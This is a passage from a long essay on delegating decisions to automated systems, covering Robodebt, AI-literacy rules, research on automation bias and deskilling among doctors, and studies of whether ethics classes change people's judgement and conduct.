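Article 4 deals with AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. The original version, which took effect in February 2025, required companies and public bodies to do their best to ensure that staff who worked with AI were sufficiently AI literate, given their training and the people the system would affect. The European Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal would have lightened this duty by having governments encourage employers to train staff instead of requiring it. Neither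 version required anyone to test what staff had learned.

Robodebt might have escaped all three articles, because the Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and the royal commission described Robodebt as a set of rigid business rules. European data protection law would have been more useful to the people accused of owing debts, because it covers decisions made solely by automated means whether or not the software counts as AI. Holmes's proposals avoid the problem by applying to automation in general. In passages quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission called for systems with "human agency" at their centre and for agencies to let independent experts examine their rules. Such an expert could have found the flaw quickly by testing the averaging rule on one irregular payslip.

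### What public servants have been taught since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a good deal of training. It wanted an induction course for the whole public service and lessons in administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions. It said lawyers at both departments should be trained regularly on their duty to stay independent and on citing statutes and cases in their advice. The 2017 advice that defended averaging had cited neither. The Commission also said officials should learn to document important decisions, and senior executives at Services Australia, which replaced DHS, should spend time serving the public directly.

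Each of these responds to something that went wrong. The anti-corruption commission blamed Withnell's conduct partly on his branch's "profound ignorance of social security law", and a course could reduce that ignorance. A month at a Centrelink counter might have taught an executive that people on benefits seldom earn the same amount every fortnight. But many of those involved already knew about the problem. In Rest's terms, they had noticed it and judged it correctly, but lacked the motivation or the courage to act. Training lawyers to stay independent is aimed at this weakness, although a lawyer whose executives don't want to hear bad news may need protection more than a reminder of her duty.

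The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Services Australia's guidance for staff on answering customers' questions about the inquiry. The guidance mentions averaging without explaining what was wrong with it, but it is weak evidence of what the agency teaches overall. The secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations emailed all staff about the lessons of Robodebt on the day the report came out, and the department's executive board then agreed on further steps.

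In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the anti-corruption commission that agencies had carried out most of the recommendations on government lawyers, including their training, and all of those on dealing with the Ombudsman. But there seems to be no published study of whether officials who took the courses are better at recognising an unlawful debt or more likely to stop one.

A trainer could easily test whether the course works by giving new officers realistic files, a few containing an averaged debt like the woman's, and counting how many of those debts they caught. Half the officers could do this before the course and half after it, to show what the course had added. In a second exercise, a manager could tell the officer that the debt must go out by Friday, which would test whether officers act on what they notice. An agency that ran this exercise honestly would also have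 to tell officers whom they could call if the manager insisted.

Terry Carney, a legal scholar and former tribunal member who criticised averaging while the scheme was running, doubts that better procedures are enough. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms protect individuals' rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. Holmes thought ministers would have to change first. She wrote that culture in the public service "is set from the top down", and none of her training recommendations was for ministers.

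## Training doctors to use and overrule automated advice

Researchers have tested whether training helps doctors catch a machine's mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested this on officials since Robodebt. The effect of training is easier to measure in medicine because the right answer often turns up later, as when a biopsy shows whether a growth was dangerous. Hospitals also rely heavily on doctors to review what AI systems produce, but AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

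### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite other evidence, for instance by treating a harmless shadow as a tumour because the software marked it. She makes an error of omission when she overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing. Teaching her to question the marks may not help with errors of omission, because there is no mark to question.

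Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because real systems are wrong far less often and no patient depended on the answers.

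The evidence on errors of omission comes from a small study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71 per cent without prompts and 39 per cent with them. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong.

Doctors make such errors with real patients too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in about 10 per cent of cases. Contrary evidence doesn't reliably prevent these errors. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification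 of patients over their own evidence, even when the treatment had no effect.

Part of this problem arises with advice from any source. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. A course on automation bias may therefore have to teach doctors how to take advice in general.

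### Twenty hours of training

The most direct evidence on trained doctors comes from a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

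Physicians offered sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those offered some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The recommendations were flawed in only half of the second group's cases, so if sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

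The trial can't show whether the course failed, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have scored 73 per cent, or they might have scored 55. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups sound and flawed recommendations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from a language model when they have had AI-literacy training. But getting useful answers from a model is a different skill from recognising bad ones, and a course could improve the first without improving the second.

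*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason that overruling automated advice is hard. In the study, 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations, and ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds without knowing whether the change was for the better.

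A second trial with AI-trained physicians found that accuracy information and warnings did help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light warning of when to be careful. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

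The traffic light was based on the average of judgements by three language models from different families. The physicians got better results partly by using these models' ratings to decide when to doubt the original model's advice. This may protect patients well, but the trial didn't test the physicians without the light, so it doesn't show that they learned to spot errors themselves. If all the models miss the same error, a green light gives a doctor another reason not to check.

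### Practice, accountability and deciding first

Older experiments outside medicine relied less on telling people about the problem. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who knew they would be held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors. This suggests that accountability can change how people decide, as well as who takes the blame afterwards. The effect presumably depends on what people are accountable for, since Robodebt's executives answered for savings and had no reason to check a debt.

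*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its diagnosis. They still checked too little, and the experiment was too small to give a good estimate of how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent. But the method is inexpensive, and a hospital could copy it by planting known errors in practice sessions.

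A third approach is to change the software so that people must commit to an answer before they see the advice. In *To trust or to think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of interrupting the user with 199 participants. The interruptions reduced over-reliance compared with just showing people the AI's explanation. However, participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. If a hospital lets its staff choose their software, they may therefore choose designs that protect less against over-reliance.

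Doctors seem to respond to the order of events in a similar way to these participants, who weren't doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first.

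However, a doctor who commits first to "pneumonia" may stick with it even when a machine correctly suggests a blood clot in the lung. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, described below, physicians gained little from a model that did much better than they did, and the researchers suspected that some had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, having doctors commit first could stop them from accepting good advice as well as bad.

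### What happens when the AI is off

A doctor can catch a machine's mistakes only if she keeps the skill to do the work herself. Researchers were able to test this at four Polish clinics, which in late 2021 introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

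The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a relative fall of about a fifth.

The two groups of patients differed somewhat in age and sex, but the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI, so something else may have changed during those six months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same in both periods, so the doctors may have been missing mainly less serious growths. Doctors used to seeing a box around each polyp may also look less hard when no box appears, which would lower the detection rate on AI-free days without any loss of skill.

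Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether any loss persists once the software has gone. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

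| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used the AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall seen in Poland could be a temporary effect in doctors who alternate between working with and without AI.

The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced ones found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The margin of error for this group is also wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is close to the fall in Poland.

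A three-year Japanese study also found no decline. Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 matched patients examined without it at one hospital. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the software arrived kept improving without it, while weaker ones showed no significant change. However, a letter responding to the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the group without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The matching may have missed differences between the two groups, but if the letter is right, the software causes errors of omission while the usual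 quality score goes up.

### When vigilance makes things worse

Most of these studies treat following a machine's wrong advice as the failure to prevent, but rejecting its correct advice is also a failure. If a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor who always accepts its answer is also right in 90. A more vigilant doctor might correct 5 of the tool's 10 errors but wrongly override 10 of its 90 correct answers. She would be right in 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 cases, so her patients would have done better if she had accepted every answer.

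In general, let p be the share of cases that the tool gets right, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Her interventions improve accuracy only if

c × (1 − p) > f × p.

With a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. With a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. If she keeps catching half of the errors and spoiling one correct answer in nine, she becomes more of a liability as the tool improves:

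| Tool alone, correct out of 100 | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Tool plus doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 8.9 | 81.1 |
| 90 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 11 | 88.5 |

Real doctors sometimes resemble her. Goh and colleagues, whose trial Sánchez also reviews, gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It adds that people often reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts are the most likely to do so. These results strengthen Coglianese's case for a right to the better decision.

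The evidence doesn't show that doctors always get in the way of AI. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, doctors supported by AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when doctors read the scans in the usual way, and had 44 per cent less reading work. Sánchez suggests that marking a spot on a scan works well because the doctor can check it quickly, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes almost as much thought as reaching one. Written test cases also favour AI, since somebody has already asked the patient the right questions and left out most of what doesn't matter.

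The example also counts every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the five errors the vigilant doctor corrects are missed cancers, and the ten correct answers she wrongly changes lead to unnecessary second scans. Her 85 correct answers are then better than the tool's 90 if missing a cancer is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary scan, which most patients would probably say it is.

### What a course should aim at

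A course that teaches doctors only to be suspicious of automated advice will lead them to catch more errors but also to reject more correct answers. To improve overrides, instructors have to score both, on a mix of cases in which the tool is usually right, because trainees who practise only on its failures will learn to distrust everything. They should also teach where the tool tends to fail. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong answers. Doctors therefore need to learn when to get another test even if the tool's explanation is plausible.

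There are some failures that no individual doctor could learn to catch. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor or nurse who sees one alert at a time can't calculate either figure. As with Hovd's drone strikes, the remedy is to have someone track all the cases together.

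Teaching doctors to explain and take responsibility for their decisions avoids the arithmetic problem, because a doctor can do both without overriding the system. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against the English NHS has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol recommends that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with reasons other than that the system made it, and that they write those reasons down. To be able to explain her decision if the patient asks, a doctor might note that the scan shows a shadow where the software marked one, that the patient's symptoms fit, and that she will repeat the scan in six weeks in case this reading is wrong.

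In a busy clinic, the written justification could easily become a stock phrase that everyone pastes into the record, or a language model could write it for the doctor. A trainer can check for this by questioning doctors about their notes a day later, with the software closed. No study has shown that this questioning makes diagnoses more accurate. Its main purpose is to make sure that someone can answer for them, although Skitka's experiment gives some hope that it would also improve accuracy.

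Doctors should learn to leave some diagnoses to automated tools. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, a system for detecting eye damage identified 87.2 per cent of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who didn't, with no specialist checking its readings. Requiring a tired specialist to confirm each reading might only cause correct ones to be overruled. Somebody must still answer for choosing the system, monitoring its errors and what happens to the people it misses, but that doesn't require a person to check every reading.

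Accuracy is a much weaker reason to delegate when the question isn't purely diagnostic. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* quotes Benjamin Kwan, a neuroradiologist who studies how language models can summarise the evaluations of trainee doctors. He would not want a tool to decide on its own whether a trainee passes. Such a tool might predict an outcome such as future complaints, but a committee still has to judge whether a trainee who struggled during a family illness deserves another year.

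Hospitals that delegate some diagnoses to automated tools will still need doctors who can make them unaided when the tools fail. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test doctors' unassisted performance and track how often doctors disagree with their tools, though he says both ideas still need testing. Regular tests would at least show a hospital whether its doctors are getting worse at working unaided, as may have happened at the Polish clinics.

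### Diagnostic skill is not moral skill

The Polish study measured how well doctors detected adenomas, so it does not prove the moral deskilling that Vallor fears. A doctor can find every adenoma and still fail to notice that her patient is terrified of surgery and agreed to it only to please his daughter. Polyp software takes over part of the search but leaves the doctor to talk with the patient, so there is no particular reason to expect her moral perception to decline along with her detection rate. She might even listen better if the software saved her time.

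An AI system that recommends whether to operate is a more serious test, because it could take over the weighing of risks against what the patient wants. To find out whether doctors who use such a system lose moral skill, researchers could hire actors to play patients. One might mention twice, in passing, that he never wants to depend on a machine, while the software recommends dialysis, which is medically correct. Observers who don't know which doctors normally use the software could record whether each doctor notices the remark, asks about it and takes the answer into account. The observers wouldn't have to agree on whether dialysis is right for the patient, which no medical test can settle.

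The researchers would then have to randomly assign some departments to use the software for a year or more, and test all the doctors without it before and after. A decline among those who had used it would be the first real evidence for Vallor's theory in medicine. The researchers would still need to check that the doctors had lost an ability and weren't just in a hurry, perhaps by giving some of them twice as long with the patient. They would also need evidence from real consultations, since a doctor who knows she is being observed may ask a question she would otherwise skip.

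## Whether ethics classes change judgement and conduct

No test can show whether an ethics class has improved a student's moral decisions, so researchers have mostly recorded what students say. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only four relevant studies of what students do, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, though he thought the evidence was too limited to draw a conclusion. He was also pessimistic because, in his research with Joshua Rust, ethics professors behaved no better than other professors on measures ranging from answering students' emails to stealing library books.

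### A week on the ethics of meat

Seven years later, in a paper also titled *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) reported what they believe is the first controlled study to find that ordinary philosophy teaching changed conduct outside the laboratory. Singer, who is famous for his arguments against eating animals, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after a class on the subject, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

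The researchers chose meat because most philosophers who write about it agree that a typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat, so good teaching should move students towards eating less of it. Receipts also record what students buy for lunch, which makes eating meat much easier to measure than honesty or kindness.

In 2017, 1,332 students were taking four introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of their discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the other half covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering involved in producing it. They then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and could watch an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. The assistants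 raised arguments on both sides, though all who taught the meat groups were vegetarians.

Assignment to groups was only partly random. In the spring, the researchers opened places in paired groups a few at a time, which came close to a lottery. They couldn't do this in the autumn, so the two sets of students may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

About a week after the discussions, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The difference in average agreement was 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers also obtained dining-card records for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The fall seemed to last at least several weeks.

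A second measure of conduct showed no difference between the groups. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and in each group 10 per cent of those who used it bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. But only a third of the vouchers were used, and the result is compatible with a difference of about six percentage points in either direction, so it hardly contradicts the receipt data.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the lesson with 730 students and mostly non-vegetarian assistants. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. The researchers had card records for only 113 of these students, and meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of their purchases. It hardly changed among 226 students who hadn't taken the courses. Students weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, because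 the researchers picked the comparison group by student number. The fall was about as large under non-vegetarian assistants as under vegetarian ones.

The pandemic prevented the researchers from following students for longer. Economists at Occidental College taught students about meat's effects on health and the climate. Meat purchases fell by about four percentage points, then gradually rose again within the year. A larger analysis of a climate lesson, covering more than 100,000 meals over three years, found a fall of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. It is therefore still unclear how long the effects of such lessons last.

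### Opinions that barely predict lunch

If the students had bought less meat because Rachels convinced them, those who condemned meat most strongly should have bought much less than the others. In the first study, the correlation between condemning meat and buying it was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in purchases. In the follow-up, 20 per cent of purchases by students who called eating meat unethical included meat, compared with 26 per cent of purchases by other students.

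Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the lesson may also have worked through emotion and social influence. The follow-up tested the role of emotion by showing the video to only half the groups. The video made no detectable difference to opinions, though meat purchases may have fallen further among those who saw it (from 30 to 21 per cent, compared with 30 to 25). There were clearer signs of social influence. At the end of the class, 39 per cent of students anonymously pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, but the rate ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across groups. One assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced a pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

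A class on delegation might not have the same effect. Students who had read Singer's argument against spending on luxuries were less inclined to plan to avoid such spending than students who had studied meat, so the lesson on luxuries may have backfired. Also, a benefit official often has a supervisor who wants her to close the case, whereas a student choosing lunch is under no such pressure.

### Dilemmas and democratic schools

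Psychologists had been trying to improve moral reasoning in schools since the 1960s. Lawrence Kohlberg thought moral reasoning develops in stages, from avoiding punishment, through winning approval and obeying the law, to applying general principles. His student Moshe Blatt designed a class to speed up this development. A teacher presents a dilemma, such as whether a man may steal a drug that would save his dying wife. The pupils argue about it, and the teacher supports arguments one stage above those most pupils use.

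Lind, in *Moral Dilemma Discussion Revisited*, puts the effect of these discussions at r = 0.40, where r is the correlation between taking part and scoring higher on a test of moral judgement. With groups of equal size, this corresponds to a difference of

2 × 0.40 / √(1 − 0.40²) = 0.87 standard deviations.

The average participant would then score above about four-fifths of the pupils who had not taken part, which is a large effect for a classroom method. Lind is not a neutral judge, because he uses this effect as the baseline for his own method, for which he claims r = 0.70 or more on a test he helped to devise. In his version, the teacher does not chair the discussion or give an opinion, and the pupils rank the best arguments of the side they oppose.

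*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) pooled 55 studies and found only modest effects for dilemma discussions and psychological development programmes. Courses of about 3 to 12 weeks worked best. Adults of 24 and over gained more than younger students, which is encouraging for efforts to train officials.

All 55 studies used the Defining Issues Test, which Rest designed. People read several short stories, say what the main character should do, and rank the considerations that matter most. According to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, political scientists and philosophers got the highest scores, and Rest used them to anchor the top of the scale. A higher score may therefore partly mean that students have learned which considerations philosophers prefer. The test doesn't measure what students would do in the character's place.

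Kohlberg came to think that discussing invented dilemmas was too limited, and in 1974 he helped found a small democratic school inside a public high school in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Staff and pupils in this "just community" met every week, and each had one vote on rules about things such as attendance, drugs and theft. Power, Higgins and Kohlberg describe it in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Approach to Moral Education* (1989). When someone stole nine dollars from a girl's purse, the members agreed that each would pay 15 cents to make up the loss unless the thief returned the money.

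This comes closer than any dilemma class to practice in keeping a decision, because the pupils couldn't leave it to the head teacher and had to live with the result. In interviews about everyday problems at school, pupils in such communities more often said that they ought to help one another, and that they would. This evidence is harder to interpret, because there were only a few of these schools and the pupils had chosen to join them. It also doesn't give an effect size that can fairly be compared with Lind's 0.40.

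### Courses for professionals

Training for professionals, which is closer to what a benefits office would buy, has a mixed record. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* pooled 25 programmes and found a minimal impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009) pooled 26 evaluations and called the overall effect modest. A later review of 66 studies, with 10,069 trainees, found sizeable benefits and considerable improvement over the previous decade. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* reports signs of improvement but describes the impact of most programmes as "modest at best".

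These averages combine very different courses. Medeiros, Watts and colleagues, in *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know*, note that the requirements for business ethics training lack detail about how, what and where to teach. The averages also provide little evidence about conduct. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that a 2017 review of ethics teaching in the sciences didn't try to use behaviour as a criterion, because nearly all the studies had tested reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of the rules.

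Some training may do harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* found no support for its main hypothesis, and the intervention seemed to encourage researchers to rationalise what they did. According to the article, some courses also leave trainees overconfident about handling ethical problems. An official certified in human oversight might likewise check less carefully because she trusts her own judgement more. The article suggests that changing the research environment could work better than changing individuals, which fits what happened with Robodebt.

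Rest's four parts of moral action (noticing, judging, being motivated and carrying through) show how unevenly researchers have covered the ground:

| Teaching | What researchers recorded | Part of moral action |
|---|---|---|
| Meat ethics | Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong | Judging |
| Meat ethics | Pledges to avoid it for a day | Motivation, at least as declared |
| Meat ethics | Meals bought | The result of all four together |
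| Dilemma discussions | Scores for moral reasoning | Judging |
| Just communities | What pupils said they should do and would do | Judging and declared motivation |
| Professional courses | Mostly reasoning, attitudes and knowledge, sometimes awareness | Judging and some noticing |

### Becoming responsible by practice

Most of these courses consist of talk, and Aristotle doubted that talk was enough. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he compared people who only discuss virtue to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but follow none of the advice.

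Aristotle thought, as Vallor does, that people become just by doing just acts, but he saw that nobody could ever start if only a just person could do them. He answered that people can do a just act by luck or on someone's instructions. To act justly in the full sense, they must also know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, and do so from a settled character. Suppose a trainee in a benefits office writes down her own view of every file before she opens the score, because her supervisor insists on it. After a hundred files she may have seen several claimants whom the office would have treated badly if it had relied on the score. If she then carries on because she thinks claimants are owed it, she has moved from knowing what she is doing towards choosing it for its own sake.

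Cuneen (2026), in *Generative AI and Responsibility Development*, takes a similar idea from Dewey. On this view, responsibility is mainly a readiness to notice what matters in a situation, foresee consequences and change course, and people acquire it by responding to others, getting feedback and repairing their mistakes. Cuneen would judge a classroom technology by whether it supports the student's attention or replaces it. *The AI Era Could Be Character Education’s Defining Moment*, an opinion piece from Britain's Jubilee Centre, recommends that students struggle with a task before using AI, because perseverance develops through difficulty. Both proposals are plausible, but neither comes with data. Lamb, Dykhuis and colleagues, in *Commencing character*, report that almost nobody has studied college courses designed to shape character.

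Practice also has a danger, which the British philosopher R. S. Peters described in his 1963 essay on reason and habit. Educators want people to act on reasons they have examined for themselves. Small children can't do this yet, but they form habits anyway, so Peters concluded that they have to enter the palace of reason through the courtyard of habit and tradition. The paradox is that drilling someone in a habit could make it harder for them to question it later. Peters answered that not all habits are mechanical. A person can tell the truth habitually and still notice the rare case that calls for something else, particularly if whoever taught her also gave her reasons.

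The paradox is milder for a trainee official, who is an adult and can ask on the first day why she has to write down her own view before she looks at the software's answer. It still affects which habits are worth drilling. An official drilled to override the software would resemble the over-vigilant doctor who changes more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. Writing down her view first leaves her free to accept or override the software, and after a year her notes would help her judge whether the habit was worth keeping.

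### Taking non-delegability on trust

A lecturer might tell his students that no machine may sentence a defendant, end a patient's treatment or choose whom to shoot. A student who believes this because she trusts him has deferred to him on a moral question, even though the view she has accepted is that people shouldn't hand over their moral judgement.

Students seem to pick up moral views from whoever teaches them. In the first meat study, 27 per cent of one assistant's students agreed with the reading's main claim, compared with 59 per cent of another's. In the follow-up, students whose assistants said they were vegetarian condemned meat more than students whose assistants said they weren't. Some assistants may have explained the argument better, but trust probably played a part.

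The student hasn't contradicted herself, though. On Sliwa's distinction, the lecturer has given her a belief but hasn't made a decision for her. If she becomes a judge, she will still have to weigh each defendant's case. She will have trouble with decisions the list doesn't mention. Suppose a school later asks her to approve software that decides which pupils to expel. Expulsion isn't on the list, and she can't work out whether it belongs there, because she never learned why the other decisions do.

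Aristotle and Peters would let her learn the list first and the reasons later, which is how most people learn not to lie. This only works if somebody goes back over the list with her later, which a one-day training course doesn't allow for.

A student can accept some of what a lecturer might put on the list without trusting the lecturer's moral judgement. For example, the limits that the Wisconsin court set on risk scores are a matter of law, so she can take the lecturer's word for them, as she would for a date in history, or look them up. An official can also follow such a rule at work while thinking it mistaken.

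The lecturer could teach the arguments about the moral claim itself and let students reject the list. A student who has worked through Tasioulas and Huq, and concludes that a more accurate machine should pass sentence, may have the moral understanding that a student who accepts the list on trust lacks. If the lecturer marked her down for her conclusion, he would be demanding deference. This approach fits the principle best, but some students will leave the course believing that the principle is false. Whether a teacher should accept that depends on how strong the case for the principle is.

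### Settled standard or open controversy

In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), the philosopher Michael Hand argues that teachers should try to persuade pupils of a moral standard only if its justification is robust. Where reasonable people can disagree about the justification, teachers should present the arguments and leave the question open. Disagreement alone doesn't make a question open, since one side may have reasoned badly. Hand thinks some basic standards, such as rules against killing, stealing and lying, are robustly justified. People who live together have limited sympathy for one another, compete for scarce goods, and are roughly equal in their power to do harm, so everyone has a reason to support these rules.

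The general principle of non-delegability doesn't pass this test. Huq and Coglianese know the arguments for human judges and reject them for reasons that defenders of the principle have not refuted. Philosophers are also divided on autonomous weapons. A course should therefore teach as controversial the claim that only a human may impose a criminal sentence, and present Coglianese's case as carefully as Susienka's.

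Two narrower standards have a much better claim to be taught as settled. The first is that whoever hands over a decision that could ruin someone's life must make sure that a person will answer for the result. Anybody who lives under powerful institutions has a reason to want this, and it is compatible with Huq's preference for well-calibrated machines. The second is that people must not present a decision as their own judgement if they haven't considered it, because doing so is dishonest. A judge who does this when she signs a sentence deceives the defendant, and an official who writes "I have decided" about a file she never opened deceives the person it concerns. A teacher can insist on this standard as firmly as on any other rule against lying, and still leave open whether a machine could one day pass sentence under its own name.

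Hand's test is open to dispute. Because his justification starts from conflict among rough equals, it seems to have little bearing on animals, which can't take part in any arrangement among such equals. The students at Riverside read only an article against eating meat, and the researchers could point to wide agreement among philosophers who write on the subject. Hand would presumably reply that wide agreement can't replace a robust argument.

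Another practical risk of teaching non-delegability as a controversy is that an official who wants to finish a file quickly may remember only that the experts disagree. Insisting on the two narrower standards limits the harm, because the dispute over machine judges does not excuse her pretending to have read the file.

### The measurement that is missing

Nobody seems to have measured whether an ethics class makes people more willing to keep a decision they could hand over. The Karlsruhe charity experiments measured that willingness but involved no teaching. The meat studies measured how teaching affected students' lunch choices.

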